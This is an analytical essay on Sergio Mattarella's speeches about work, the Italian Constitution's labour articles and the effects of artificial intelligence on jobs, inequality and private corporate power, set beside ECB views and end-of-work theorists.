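# Sergio Mattarella on artificial intelligence, work and the dignity of labour

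## The president's role and the constitutional argument about work

Sergio Mattarella has been President of the Italian Republic since 2015 and is now in his second term. A former law professor and judge of the Constitutional Court, he speaks about work every year on or around 1 May, Labour Day, and at ceremonies for workers and entrepreneurs. Since 2019 he has also spoken about artificial intelligence. He holds that technology must serve the person, and that people and their elected institutions must decide how it changes work. He starts from the Italian Constitution, in force since 1948, which founds the Republic on work. He had made most of this argument before he applied it to AI.

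### What an Italian president can do

Italy is a parliamentary republic, and its president does not govern. *The Constitution of the Republic of Italy* (2023), the Chamber of Deputies' official English text, sets out the office. Parliament, joined by delegates from the regions, elects the president for seven years. The president is head of state and "represents national unity". He appoints the prime minister, can dissolve Parliament, promulgates laws, may send messages to the two Houses and confers the honours of the Republic. This last duty explains the setting of many of the speeches, because the Stars of Merit for Labour, a state honour for long-serving employees, are also awarded on 1 May.

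Mattarella cannot set a minimum wage, fund retraining or regulate algorithms, because parliament and the government make labour and technology policy. The two Houses pass the laws, and the prime minister directs the general policy of a government that needs their confidence. The president cannot propose bills. He can send a law back once, with reasons, but must promulgate it if the Houses pass it again. His official acts need the signature of a minister, who takes responsibility for them.

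A Labour Day speech carries the standing of the president's office, and the labour minister, employers and union representatives are usually there to hear it. It is less formal than a presidential message to Parliament and obliges nobody to act.

Mattarella mostly keeps to these limits, and sometimes says so. The Quirinale, the president's palace and office, has collected his Labour Day speeches of 2015 to 2021 as *Interventi del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella in materia di lavoro*. In 2016 he said that it was not his task to judge the merits of pension and tax measures, and added only that everything should serve the recovery of employment. He had been a little bolder in 2015, when he spoke well of tax incentives for permanent contracts, though he was careful to note that parties of very different kinds had wanted them. As a result of this restraint, he is much clearer about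 what the country should aim at than about which policies would achieve it.

### The four articles

The wording of Article 1, "Italy is a democratic Republic, founded on work", was a compromise. The Camera dei deputati's *I fondamenti della Costituzione repubblicana* (2023) recounts that the left in the Constituent Assembly of 1946–47 wanted a "Republic of workers". The phrase reminded moderates of the "people's democracies" that the Soviet Union was about to impose on eastern Europe. A group around the republican Ugo La Malfa proposed a republic founded on rights of liberty and rights of labour. The left's version lost by 239 votes to 227, according to Bollettino ADAPT's *Art. 1, storia di un compromesso e panoramica sull’articolo 1 degli altri*, and on 22 March 1947 the Assembly settled on an amendment whose first signatory was the young Christian Democrat Amintore Fanfani.

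Fanfani told the Assembly that the formula ruled out a republic resting "on privilege, on hereditary nobility, on the toil of others". It rested instead on each person's duty, which was also a right, to find in free effort the capacity to be and to contribute to the good of the national community. Mattarella (2024), in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella in occasione della visita*, a speech at Cosenza in Calabria, shortened Fanfani's wording to "not on privilege, not on the toil of others" and finished the sentence in his own words, "but on the work of all". The shorter version is easier to remember, but it loses Fanfani's stress on duty and self-realisation. The second omission is odd, because Mattarella turns to self-realisation next in his own argument.

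The second paragraph of Article 3 requires the Republic to remove the economic and social obstacles that restrict citizens' freedom and equality and so prevent "the full development of the human person" and the participation of all workers in the country's political, economic and social life. The first paragraph's guarantee of equality before the law was familiar from nineteenth-century liberal constitutions, but the duty to act on the material causes of inequality was new. The Camera dei deputati counts this duty as part of the most distinctive core of the text.

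In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella in occasione della Celebrazione*, a speech at Pontedera in Tuscany, Mattarella (2026) made the same point by quoting Meuccio Ruini, who chaired the commission that drafted the Constitution. Ruini saw a "new phase" of history opening because "purely political democracy" was for the first time joined to the prospect of "a social and economic democracy". Mattarella added that this task is a common goal for political programmes that legitimately differ. This framing lets a president who has to stay above the parties press for employment as something the Constitution has already settled, and leave the dispute over methods to others.

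Article 4 recognises the right of all citizens to work and requires the Republic to promote the conditions that make that right effective. It also gives every citizen a duty to perform, according to ability and choice, "an activity or a function" that contributes to society's material or spiritual progress. This duty is wider than paid employment; someone who looks after a sick parent would seem to meet it. Article 36 gives workers a right to pay in proportion to the quantity and quality of their work, and in every case enough to give them and their families "a free and decent livelihood". The Italian word for "decent" here is *dignitosa*, which is closer to "dignified" and connects pay to the language of dignity that runs through the speeches.

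In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella al Distretto della Meccatronica*, a speech to engineering workers and employers at Reggio Emilia, Mattarella (2023) read out Articles 4 and 36, along with the guarantee of equal pay for women in Article 37, and asked of the founding formula, "Have we fully fulfilled this precept?" He did not answer yes or no, but the shortcomings he listed imply that Italy has not. He credited the country with great progress since the war, then said it still lacked full employment for the young, for women and in the south, secure contracts, safe workplaces and growing wages. He especially criticised the temptation to accept "poor work", meaning jobs whose pay does not allow a decent life.

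### From dignity to full employment

The speeches are short and ceremonial, and Mattarella never sets out his reasoning as a proof. The Cosenza speech comes closest.

Mattarella begins by saying that "work is freedom", first of all freedom from need, and then a means of expressing oneself and finding fulfilment. He adds that work is also the contribution each person can and should make to the life of society. He means these three things when he speaks of the dignity of labour. At Reggio Emilia he called work an "index of dignity" because it is so closely tied to each person's plan of life.

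He concludes from this that work "is not a commodity". He grants that labour has a value in the market, and that the market would have neither substance nor quality without human creativity. But he argues that work means more than an economic good because people realise their personality through it, so its price cannot fully measure it.

Mattarella did not mention the phrase's history. On 10 May 1944, at a conference in Philadelphia, the International Labour Organization, the body in which governments, employers and workers agree labour standards, unanimously adopted a declaration of its aims. Hansard (1944) printed the text for the British Parliament a month later. Its first listed principle is that "labour is not a commodity", which the conference presented as a reaffirmation of an older principle. Perulli (2018), a legal commentary, argues that the declaration was much more than a statement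 of the organisation's objectives, since it was the first international declaration of rights meant to apply "to all people everywhere". Italy drafted its Constitution two to three years later, and Article 35 commits the Republic to promote international agreements and organisations that affirm labour rights. Mattarella was therefore largely restating settled international doctrine.

Mattarella said at Cosenza that the human and constitutional importance of work should keep institutions at every level, and economic and social actors, from being satisfied until they achieve "full good employment". In the same speech he rejected as false the prospect of an "end of work", in which machines might make most human employment unnecessary.

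This last step needs more support than the others. Someone can agree that labour is not a commodity and still conclude that people should do less of it, or that the state should pay everyone an income whether or not they have a job. A benefit cheque can provide freedom from need, and people can express themselves through unpaid activity. But a cheque does not obviously supply the third good, a recognised share in making the common life, and the argument for *employment* depends heavily on that good. Mattarella can draw on the Constitution here, because Article 3 makes workers' participation in the country's organisation a public aim and Article 4 names work as the thing to be promoted. A reader who does not start from the Italian text would need a separate defence of the premise.

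Cavino observes in *Il diritto dovere al lavoro* that, under the scholar Rescigno's classification, the word "workers" in Article 3 would exclude pensioners, students, people with disabilities and the involuntarily unemployed, which would violate equality. Mattarella's phrasing can raise the same worry. He said in 2019 that without work the dignity of the individual is "mortified". If this meant that dignity comes from having a job, it would conflict with the first paragraph of Article 3, which gives all citizens equal social dignity whatever their personal and social condition. The better reading is that people already have dignity and that work is a principal way of expressing it, so involuntary unemployment wrongs people without lowering their worth. This reading fits his Labour Day speeches, which he regularly closes with good wishes to the retired and to those still looking for a job,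 and his 2018 call for greater regard for care work.

### What the right to work guarantees

In March 1947 the jurist Piero Calamandrei told the Assembly that "founded on work" was a beautiful phrase, but asked what he should tell his students it meant in law. Bergonzini (2024), in *Corte costituzionale, licenziamenti illegittimi e piena occupazione*, follows the debate. Several members feared that a right to work that the state could not honour would be a mockery to millions of unemployed people, and Ruini warned of exasperation at a broken promise. Gustavo Ghidini, who reported for the subcommittee on economic and social questions, replied that the right would at least have negative force, because the Constitutional Court would have to strike down any law passed by a future majority to limit or abolish it. The socialist Lelio Basso said that the rest of the Constitution would not be true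 until the articles on work came true.

The Court answered in 1965, in a case that arose from a dispute in Calabria. Six dismissed workers had sued their employers, and the local judge asked whether Article 4 was compatible with a Civil Code rule that let an employer end an open-ended contract without giving a reason. The judge conceded that nobody could demand a job from the state or from a company. But he argued that people who already had jobs had a stronger claim, and that their right to work should limit the employer's power to dismiss them.

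The Corte costituzionale disagreed in *Sentenza 45/1965* (1965), holding that the right to work is a fundamental freedom to choose one's work and how one does it. This right gives the state two duties. It may not make or keep laws that deny this freedom or discriminate in it, and it must direct all public powers towards creating conditions in which every citizen fit for work can find employment. But Article 4 gives no one a right to obtain a job. The judges found proof of this in the article itself, which requires the state to promote employment because the economy does not yet offer work to all. They concluded that, without a right to get a job, there is no right to keep one either.

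So the right to work entitles no one to a job. But in the same ruling the judges wrote that Article 4 requires lawmakers to surround dismissals with safeguards, and noted that an unlimited power to dismiss was no longer a general principle of Italian law. In 1966 Parliament made employers justify dismissals, and in 1970 it gave many unfairly dismissed workers the right to return to their jobs. In judgment 46 of 2000 the Court allowed a referendum on abolishing that right, because reinstatement was only one of the possible ways to carry out the constitutional principle, and lawmakers had discretion over both timing and method.

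The constitutional argument about work involves two kinds of norm. The freedom to choose one's occupation binds immediately, and a court can strike down a statute that violates it. Article 36 is also worded as a right that workers hold. Full employment, by contrast, is a goal that governments and parliaments must keep trying to reach, but that an unemployed person cannot enforce. The phrase does not appear in the Constitution, and Bergonzini describes it as an aim outside the law, at which public policies must, or may, be directed. Mattarella's more careful statements respect this difference. In 2015 he called the search for full employment a moral and civil obligation, and in 2019 he called full employment "an objective to strive for" and a goal that nobody can delete from the Constitution. But when he says without qualification that "work is a right", as he did at Reggio Emilia, a listener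 could easily take him to promise more than the Court allows.

Some scholars think the Court allows too little. Federico Mancini, whose 1975 commentary Bergonzini discusses, found a fallacy in the judgment of 1965. Although a person can keep only what he has, it does not follow that he must have had a right to obtain something in order to have a right to keep it. Others complain that the Court considers whether some protection against dismissal exists but gives little weight to its form, although even generous compensation cannot replace what a job contributes to a person's independence and social life.

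The opposite worry is that strong protection for people in work keeps others out. Mancini also raised this doubt, and criticised it, but more lawmakers came to share it in later decades. The Jobs Act, the labour reform whose 2015 decree weakened protection against unfair dismissal, drew on the idea that easier dismissal would encourage hiring. Bergonzini sees something new in judgment 194 of 2018, where the Court accepted that fighting unemployment could justify the legislature's intervention. A government can thus invoke the same constitutional goal to strengthen job security or to loosen it. Mattarella's "full good employment" weighs against creating more jobs by making them worse, but it does not settle how hard it should be to dismiss someone, which the Constitution leaves to Parliament.

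## Labour Day speeches from 2019 to 2026

Mattarella has discussed AI in five Labour Day speeches: at the Quirinale in 2019, Reggio Emilia in 2023, Cosenza in 2024, Latina in 2025 and Pontedera in 2026. AI takes up roughly 4 to 8 per cent of each text, and most of the rest is about older problems such as deaths at work, low pay and unemployment among the young and in the south. People who only read about the speeches in newspapers could easily miss the subject. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Labour, Mattarella*, a report on the 2026 speech, led with the thousand people who die at work each year and did not mention AI.

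### From robots to AI

On 1 May 2017, two years before he mentioned AI, Mattarella told his guests at the Quirinale that automation and robotics were producing new professions, some still undefined and others already short of workers. He wanted more graduates with advanced computing skills and more school-leavers with technical qualifications. He also warned that the changes could widen social divisions, and said that institutions had to govern them to prevent job losses, lower wages and further inequality. He added that Italy could not aim to compete through the "devaluation of work", because it would lose.

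Mattarella mentioned AI by name in 2019, in two paragraphs that make up about 8 per cent of the speech. He said that some professions and old tasks were undoubtedly disappearing while new jobs were coming into being. He gave no figures and did not say whether the new jobs would outnumber those lost. The country could not meet such changes "only with defensive positions", he said, and he called for continuing training, social security that would support and protect people as they moved between jobs, and private and public investment in leading sectors. He also said that Italy's taxes on income from work were among the highest in the developed world. He did not explicitly ask for a cut, but he was probably suggesting one.

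Mattarella's model was Italy's response to earlier major changes in heavy industry, chemicals and textiles, when, he recalled, the country set up large programmes to convert both jobs and production. The comparison assumes that growing sectors can take in displaced workers. He had some support for this in 2019, since he could point to innovative companies that could not fill their vacancies while many young people, especially in the south, had no work. If that is the problem, training is a sensible answer, but it would help much less if the growing sectors themselves came to need fewer people.

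Six weeks later Mattarella spoke in Geneva at the centenary conference of the International Labour Organization. He said that rapid innovation and the worldwide reorganisation of production, if nobody governed them, could have unpredictable consequences, though he did not name AI. He said any answer about the future of work had to start again from the principles of the Philadelphia declaration, and he put first the principle that labour is not a commodity.

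Mattarella then did not mention AI in his Labour Day speeches for three years. He spoke mostly about the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, although in 2020 he also asked Italy to make good use of digitalisation instead of merely undergoing it. *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella* (Mattarella, 2022) was mostly about deaths at work and the recovery that the war in Ukraine had interrupted. In it, he discussed technology as a means of protecting workers and helping injured people to recover.

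### A right to training

Mattarella returned to AI at Reggio Emilia on 29 April 2023, in two long sentences that made up about 5 per cent of the speech. The local companies work in mechatronics, which combines mechanical engineering with electronics and software. Mattarella said their factories now faced the test of managing data and, inevitably, that of AI, "with the benefits and the unknowns" it brings. He expected work to change and dialogue between unions and employers' organisations to produce new rights. His example, which he credited to that day's discussion, was a right to training that would belong to the individual worker and help defend employment.

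The Italian term he used, *diritto soggettivo*, is a technical term for an entitlement that a particular person can claim from somebody else. In 2019 he had described training as something the country needed, and now he described it as something a worker could demand. The change is significant because it would move training out of the category of public goals, where the Constitutional Court has left full employment, and into that of individual rights.

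Mattarella did not say who would have to provide the training, who would pay for it or how many hours it would cover. A right set by collective bargaining covers only the workers under those agreements unless Parliament extends it, so it might miss the self-employed and people who have already lost their jobs. A worker can also complete all the training on offer and still be out of work. But the proposal fits his earlier warning about defensive positions, because he wanted to protect people's employment by giving them new skills, without preserving every old task.

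### The end of work as a false prospect

Mattarella made only one real argument about AI in a Labour Day speech, on 30 April 2024, when he visited farming and food businesses around Cosenza. It takes up about 140 words, or 7 per cent of the text. He said that someone had announced the "end of history" more than thirty years earlier, and that events had amply refuted the idea. He was alluding to Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy had no serious rival left. Now, he said, people were talking about the "end of work" as a goal of modernity.

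He said that some of them wanted to replace "human imperfection" with machines more than to free people from toil, and that these machines would include an AI they believed could eliminate every error. He argued that this would remove human creativity, whose value is "immense and irreplaceable", and so limit people's freedom in its most fascinating aspect, "their thought, their work". He concluded that the end of work was an alarming prospect, not a dream, and had nothing to do with the good use of AI, which he called a "precious tool".

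Mattarella objects here to handing over thinking and making to machines. He treats liberation from toil separately, so his objection does not cover a machine that lifts crates or picks fruit. In his phrase about freedom, the word for "work" is *opera*, meaning what a person makes or accomplishes, rather than the *lavoro* of Article 1. People can have a lot of *lavoro* and very little *opera*, or the reverse, and his argument depends on keeping the two together.

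He also called the prospect "false", which could mean that work will not end or that its end is undesirable. The comparison with the end of history suggests he meant a failed prediction. On that reading, the record so far supports him. Cavalca and Mingione (2024), in *Le teorie della fine del lavoro, ideologie e provocazioni*, review the writers who have forecast the end of work since the 1970s and find that machines have replaced workers only to a limited extent. Jobs grew in logistics, care and the emerging economies. Fiat's highly automated factory of the 1980s followed the same idea that technology could replace workers, which failed because automation still needed many workers to manage it. But the forecasters were writing before AI was central to the debate, and their mistakes about factories are weak evidence about software that drafts, designs and plans.

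In the rest of the passage, Mattarella presented the end of work as a false ideal. If it would harm creativity and freedom, it would be bad even if it were possible. This claim needs to be tested against the views of people who hold that ideal, but Mattarella named none of them.

### Creativity without a job

The best-known Italian among them, the sociologist Domenico De Masi, does not fit Mattarella's description. A year before the Cosenza speech, in *È ora di ripensare il lavoro*, De Masi (2023) restated ten theses he had first published in 1993. He saw human progress as a gradual liberation, from slavery by the Middle Ages, then from toil by the mid-twentieth century, and now from work altogether. He expected machines to take over almost all physical labour and much of the intellectual labour that consists of following instructions. Humans would keep "the monopoly of creativity", along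 with ethics, solidarity, critical thought and problem-solving.

De Masi hoped for a life of "creative idleness", by which he meant a human capacity for reflection, invention and play. He valued creativity as highly as Mattarella does, but thought that jobs often hinder it because bureaucracy inside organisations constantly gets in the way. He accused governments of creating precarious, stressful little jobs to keep up the appearance of employment, when they should have been redesigning society around shorter working hours.

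De Masi also rejected Mattarella's 2019 comparison with earlier conversions. Workers had moved from agriculture to industry, from industry to services and from services to information. But he argued that each receiving sector now takes in fewer people than the others release, so unemployment becomes structural. Cavalca and Mingione's account of what has happened so far counts against that prediction. De Masi's claim about creativity does not depend on the prediction, because someone could expect plenty of jobs and still prefer a society with fewer of them.

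Others have held similar views. Around 1930, John Maynard Keynes expected rising productivity to leave people with the problem of how to use their freedom wisely and well. Cavalca and Mingione report that the French writer André Gorz wanted a "society of liberated time" in which cultural and social life would count for more than the economy. Guy Aznar proposed funding it with a second cheque for people who worked less, on top of their wages and anything they earned in their free time. The sociologist Dominique Méda went further, arguing that work had acquired its "magic" only in the past two centuries and that people ought to stop seeing it as magical.

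In Italy the idea also reached party politics. Beppe Grillo, the comedian who co-founded the Five Star Movement, published an article called "Society without work" on 14 March 2018. Michelini (2018) records in *Il reddito di cittadinanza è un diritto naturale?* that a columnist in the *Corriere della Sera* promptly accused Grillo of utopianism and Marxism. During the pandemic, Grillo's blog published a call for a universal basic income, paid to rich and poor alike by right of birth, so that individuals could develop in a "free, creative" way.

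All these writers reply to Mattarella that people can create without a job. A pensioner who writes novels thinks and makes things, though nobody employs her. If machines took over most paid work and she had enough to live on, her thought and her *opera* (what she creates) would be as free as before. The argument that the end of work is alarming because creativity would disappear fails in her case, since only her *lavoro* (paid work) has ended.

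The argument is also weakest for some of the workers Mattarella spoke about that day. Later in the Cosenza speech he condemned the gangmasters who exploit seasonal farm labourers and the "inhuman conditions" of these workers, some of whom have no name or identity to their employers. It would be strange to tell such a worker that a harvesting machine threatens his creativity, although he may well need the wage, which is a separate objection to the machine.

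De Masi's position also has a weak point, because he assumed that creativity would stay a human monopoly, and machines now write, compose and solve problems. In *Doc-Humanity*, the Turin philosopher Maurizio Ferraris (2022) accepts that machines can produce symphonies but denies that they can enjoy them. He argues that although workers may become superfluous, human beings remain necessary because they still produce value by consuming. In *Webfare*, he explains that online consumption leaves records, which platforms use to build artificial intelligence, and that the platforms keep far more of the resulting value than users do. He proposes a digital welfare system in response, and hopes that people will use the time automation gives them to make progress.

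Mattarella's argument is much stronger against a future in which people mainly consume. A person who listens to machine-written symphonies all day may be comfortable and entertained, but she is not exercising the freedom to think and make that he described at Cosenza, even if the machine composes better than people do. Machines can replace human creativity as a source of products, and an orchestra may one day prefer a machine's score. They cannot replace it as something a person does, because if someone or something else does her thinking, she has not done it herself. This part of the argument holds, and it gives a reason to resist any arrangement in which people stop using their own judgment because a machine makes fewer mistakes, whether or not they have jobs.

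To reach his conclusion about *employment*, Mattarella needs to add that most people can exercise their creativity only, or at least best, through work that others pay for or recognise. He could try to get there by defining work more widely, but this would weaken his case for full employment. The philosopher Mari, in *Il lavoro e l'Intelligenza Artificiale generativa*, counts as work any active commitment that produces effects for oneself or for others, and finds in all of it a striving for creativity and for control over one's own time. Only passive free time is excluded. On this view, Hannah Arendt's separation of labour, work and action is fading, and the pensioner with her novels is working. Article 4, which refers to an "activity or function", is nearly as broad. But if creative idleness is a kind of work, De Masi never proposed to end work, and the case against the end of work is no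 longer a case for full employment.

The better additional premise is the practical one that, for most people today, losing a job also means losing income, colleagues, equipment and a public that wants what they make. De Masi partly concedes this, saying that people experience unemployment as poverty and exclusion, and that liberation from work would need new forms of welfare and even training in creative idleness. Jeremy Rifkin, who popularised the phrase "the end of work", thought that many people measured their own worth by their employment. As Cavalca and Mingione explain, he and the German sociologist Ulrich Beck therefore wanted to pay people for voluntary and community activity rather than break the link with work. Cavalca and Mingione also complain that neither Keynes nor Méda explains how a society would make the transition.

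With this premise, Mattarella has a reasonable case against letting employment disappear before something replaces it. This conclusion is more modest than his own, and a generous basic income, good public workshops and a culture that honoured unpaid work would weaken it. The premise also commits him to caring about what jobs are like, since a dull job does little for anyone's creativity. The organisational sociologist Butera (2024), in *Qualità della vita di lavoro e felicità*, recalls arguing with De Masi about this. De Masi's solution was creative idleness, and Butera's was to redesign work and make it more professional. Mattarella's argument seems to need a programme like Butera's, although Mattarella did not set one out at Cosenza.

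### Working conditions and the value of work

The following year, Mattarella came closer to addressing the quality of jobs. He gave *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella* (Mattarella, 2025) on 29 April at a pharmaceutical plant in Latina, south of Rome. The day before, the International Labour Organization had devoted its world day for health and safety at work to AI and digitalisation. He took up its warning about risks to working conditions, which accompany "the great opportunities offered", but did not say which risks he meant. The passage makes up about 4 per cent of the speech, the smallest share of the five. Still, the warning concerns people who keep their jobs, whom the phrase "end of work" does not cover.

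Near the end, Mattarella observed that many jobs of a few decades ago no longer exist and that others will soon appear. He said that the character of work "as an expression of human creativity and dignity" does not fade. At Cosenza he had described creativity as something that machines might remove, but here he treated it as a permanent feature of work in any occupation. This view is more reassuring but harder to defend, since many existing jobs involve very little creativity.

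On 21 March 2026 he continued the theme in a message to a Florence conference of the Knights of Labour, entrepreneurs who hold a state order of merit. The conference title mentioned both the Renaissance workshop and artificial intelligence. In *Il messaggio del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella*, Mattarella (2026) called creativity a distinctive mark of the Italian experience, from the crafts to modern industry, and described the spread of AI as "an opportunity to be governed". He said the aim was to make the most of people's skills, so that the labour market could become more dynamic and inclusive.

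On 30 April 2026 Mattarella spoke in Pontedera, the Tuscan town where Piaggio makes the Vespa scooter. About 8 per cent of the speech deals with technology and AI. He said that technological acceleration transforms work rather than eliminating it, but immediately added that the transformation could also bring forms of "devaluation" of work, which the country must prevent. He offered no evidence for the first claim, which is stronger than any he had made before. In 2019 he had said only that some jobs were going and others arriving.

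Near the end of the speech, Mattarella introduced the subject of AI by citing Carlo Cattaneo, the nineteenth-century Milanese writer and economist who founded the journal *Il Politecnico*. In an 1845 essay on industry and morals, Cattaneo had written that scientific discoveries were becoming linked by many threads to the labours of the workshop, "raising them to high dignity". Mattarella credited this polytechnic culture with joining humanism to science and giving rise to a "civilisation of machines" with the person at its centre. The phrase was also the title of a magazine that the poet and engineer Leonardo Sinisgalli founded in 1953. Mattarella said that AI is a new frontier on which the country must reaffirm its values.

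Cattaneo's ideas suit a factory town and give Mattarella an answer to anyone who thinks that machines and the dignity of labour are inherently opposed. They are a less certain guide to AI. Cattaneo described knowledge coming into the workshop, where workers could learn it and become more skilled. An AI system can also bring knowledge to workers, but it can instead take over the part of the job that required knowledge and leave them the rest. Mattarella's worry about devaluation implies that he sees this possibility, though he did not say what would determine which outcome occurs.

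He did not define devaluation either. It might mean lower pay, less skill or less respect. In the same speech he described self-employed people who depend on a single client, most of them under thirty, as "self-employed without autonomy", but he did not connect them with AI. Even so, his Cosenza argument fits the danger of devaluation better than it fitted the end of work. A clerk who spends her days approving a machine's drafts still has her job, but it involves much less thinking. De Masi's reply does not help her, because she has gained no free time in exchange.

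## The Venice speech of June 2026 on jobs, inequality and private power

Seven weeks after Pontedera, Mattarella gave a speech entirely about AI in Venice, at the nineteenth symposium of COTEC Europe, which brings together three foundations that promote innovation in Italy, Spain and Portugal. The programme, COTEC Europe's *Rethinking work in the age of AI* (2026), scheduled a concert at La Fenice opera house for the evening of 16 June and discussions on the island of San Giorgio Maggiore for the following day. King Felipe VI of Spain, the Portuguese president António José Seguro and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), took part, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, Mattarella to the EU*. The heads of the three foundations signed a memorandum on AI.

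In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella, al XIX Simposio Cotec*, Mattarella argued that AI now reaches work that requires thought, that some people may lose their jobs to it, and that it favours those who already have capital, energy, data and skills. Because very few private companies control the technology, he also saw a question of sovereignty, that is, of who has the last word on a society's security and its citizens' rights.

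### Cognitive tasks and the loss of jobs

Mattarella said that earlier technological revolutions mainly affected manual and repetitive activities, while generative AI acts directly on writing, analysis, design, consultancy and decision support. In *AI and the euro area economy*, ECB board member Philip Lane (2026) describes the same advance, from narrow systems that recognise patterns to models that can perform complex cognitive tasks. Mattarella's contrast is a little too sharp, since office computers took over bookkeeping and filing decades ago. But those computers followed fixed instructions, which a system that can draft a contract or a marketing plan does not need. This makes his 2019 comparison with the conversion of heavy industry harder to rely on. A redundant steelworker's children could find office work, but it is less clear where people should go when office work itself is changing.

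Mattarella gave job losses only half a sentence, mentioning changes in the labour market and the professions, "with the potential loss of jobs in existing activities", before turning to inequality. At Pontedera he had said that technology transforms work rather than eliminating it. The two statements are compatible if he meant work as a whole at Pontedera and particular jobs in Venice. An insurer might replace thirty claims handlers with software in the same year that a hospital hires thirty nurses, leaving the country with as much work as before. The statements would conflict only if the jobs lost permanently outnumbered the jobs created, and in Venice he made no forecast about that. The Venice wording is fairer to the claims handlers, who have lost their jobs and may be unable to become nurses.

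So far there is little sign of large-scale displacement in the euro area. *ECB's Lagarde says AI is boosting productivity* (Cygnus, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Lagarde saw AI raising productivity without causing widespread job losses, although policymakers were still watching for longer-term effects. This is only partly reassuring, because three months earlier, in *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) had said that the technology's aggregate impact on productivity was "still barely visible in the data". If AI had hardly changed productivity, it is no surprise that it had hardly changed employment.

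Layoffs are also a partial measure. Where dismissal is difficult, an employer may keep its staff and stop recruiting. Young applicants would then lose out first, and they do not appear in any count of redundancies.

Estimates of what could happen often start from "exposure", which means, roughly, that AI could do or help with a large part of the tasks in a job. ECB research that Lagarde cited in April 2025 classes between 23 and 29 per cent of workers in Europe as highly exposed. Exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs. Of two equally exposed translators, one may lose her clients to a machine while the other uses it to take on twice as many. Lagarde said the figure did not necessarily mean a "job apocalypse", and that AI could reasonably be expected to displace some jobs and create others, as earlier technologies had. She thought the outcome would depend mainly on whether AI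 automates people's work or augments it. She was more worried about the speed of change, and found it hard to see how a massive reallocation of jobs could avoid "a major backlash", given Europe's social model and strong job protection.

Lagarde also told a committee of the European Parliament in September 2026 that rapid and widespread adoption of AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year to productivity over a decade, according to Torbidoni (2026), in *Lagarde mette in guardia dalla 'bolla' dell'IA*. After ten years that comes to 3 or 4 per cent, so the economy would need about 3 or 4 per cent less labour to produce what it does today. If people bought more, it might need no less labour at all. The forecast is modest beside Mattarella's claim that AI is acting on industry and services "with unprecedented speed". But it is an average, and could hide heavy losses in a few occupations. It will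 also be too low if firms adopt new models as quickly as the models are improving.

In Venice, Lagarde was more concerned about job losses from a financial crisis than from technology itself. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB* quotes her as saying that financial crises have destroyed more jobs and wealth in recent history than technology ever has. She saw the conditions for another in the AI boom. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Markets* reports her pointing out that technology-related investment in the United States had passed the levels of the dot-com bubble, that seven companies made up almost a third of the market, and that their debts were rising. On this account, a worker in Turin could lose her job because investors had paid too much for AI companies, even if no machine had learned to do her work.

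Mattarella did not mention this danger, which is a real gap in his account. But Lagarde's comparison does not show that displacement matters less, because she was comparing crises with past technologies, and AI may not behave like them. The remedies also differ, because many employers hire again for the same jobs when demand recovers after a crash, but they have no reason to if software now does the work.

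### Who gains, and who depends on whom

Mattarella said that AI is to a large extent "an accelerator" for those who have capital, energy, infrastructure, data and advanced skills. He said the gap between them and everyone else could widen, both within and between countries.

The evidence for the gap between countries is stronger. The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil* reports Lagarde's observation that the largest training runs, the computations that produce a new model, now cost close to a billion dollars each. Few companies can pay that, and very few of those are European. The Bundesbank's *From heritage to renewal* cites a Stanford comparison of leading model providers in which the six highest-scoring companies are all American or Chinese.

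Lagarde added, however, that deploying a model costs relatively little once someone has trained it. This complicates Mattarella's account. A furniture maker in Friuli with twelve employees lacks the enormous capital needed to build a frontier model, but it can rent one for much less, and may get more out of it than a large competitor with slow procedures. However, the supplier sets the price and conditions, and can change them.

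Felipe VI made this point in political terms in Venice, warning that being late means "being dependent on decisions taken by others". Lagarde gave the symposium a recent example. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU* reports her saying that access to the most advanced AI models had been suspended for 90 minutes over the previous weekend. She called this a reminder of Europe's "profound vulnerability", since the continent relies on systems from a handful of companies in a single country. A hospital or ministry that had reorganised its work around such a model would notice even an interruption that short.

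Inequality among workers in the same country is harder to establish. American Banker's *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe* reports that Lagarde expected a more unequal labour market even if AI augments more work than it automates. That is plausible, because AI may benefit some people much more than others, but it is still an expectation. Exposure rates and productivity forecasts do not measure pay, so they cannot show whether AI has already widened the gap between a well-paid engineer and a badly paid clerk. Mattarella spoke cautiously of a "possible increase" in inequality.

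### A king in his own house

Mattarella was much less careful about the companies. He said that "very few private entities" control the new technologies. They are invading areas that until recently belonged to states and treaty-based organisations, "starting with space". He said they have become so powerful that they claim the right to ignore every rule, if not to sweep it away. He called them new actors "of imponderable legitimacy" in a new international disorder. He named no company, though the reference to space limits which ones he could have meant.

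Inequality alone would not justify this language, because a country can be very unequal and still govern itself. Earlier in the speech, Mattarella asked what values guide the computers behind AI and what goals somebody has programmed them to pursue. He said that in a free society the criterion that regulates everyone's life is responsibility, "rendering account". He therefore objects less to the companies' wealth than to their making decisions for the public without answering to it.

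Mattarella illustrated the limits of power with a Latin maxim, *Quilibet in domo sua dicitur rex* ("everyone is called king in his own house"), which he credited to a brilliant Italian jurist of eight hundred years ago, whom he did not name. In his slightly stronger Italian version, everyone "must be considered sovereign" there. He said the principle had broken the absolute power of the states of that time by giving each person a sphere that the ruler could not enter. He added that a person is sovereign in his own house but "not in that of others or in common spaces", and warned that this limit now risks being crossed. Applied this way, the maxim that once restrained the state also gives it a reason to protect individuals from companies.

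It is hard to say where the house ends. A technology company can argue that its models and data centres are its own house, that its customers came in freely, and that it is entitled to set the rules for them. An employer can say much the same about a factory. The Latin maxim does not refute these arguments, because it only works if everybody already agrees about the boundaries. Article 41 of the Italian Constitution would have served Mattarella better, though he did not cite it in Venice. It makes private enterprise free but forbids it to operate against the common good or in ways that harm safety, liberty or human dignity, so an owner's power is limited even on their own property.

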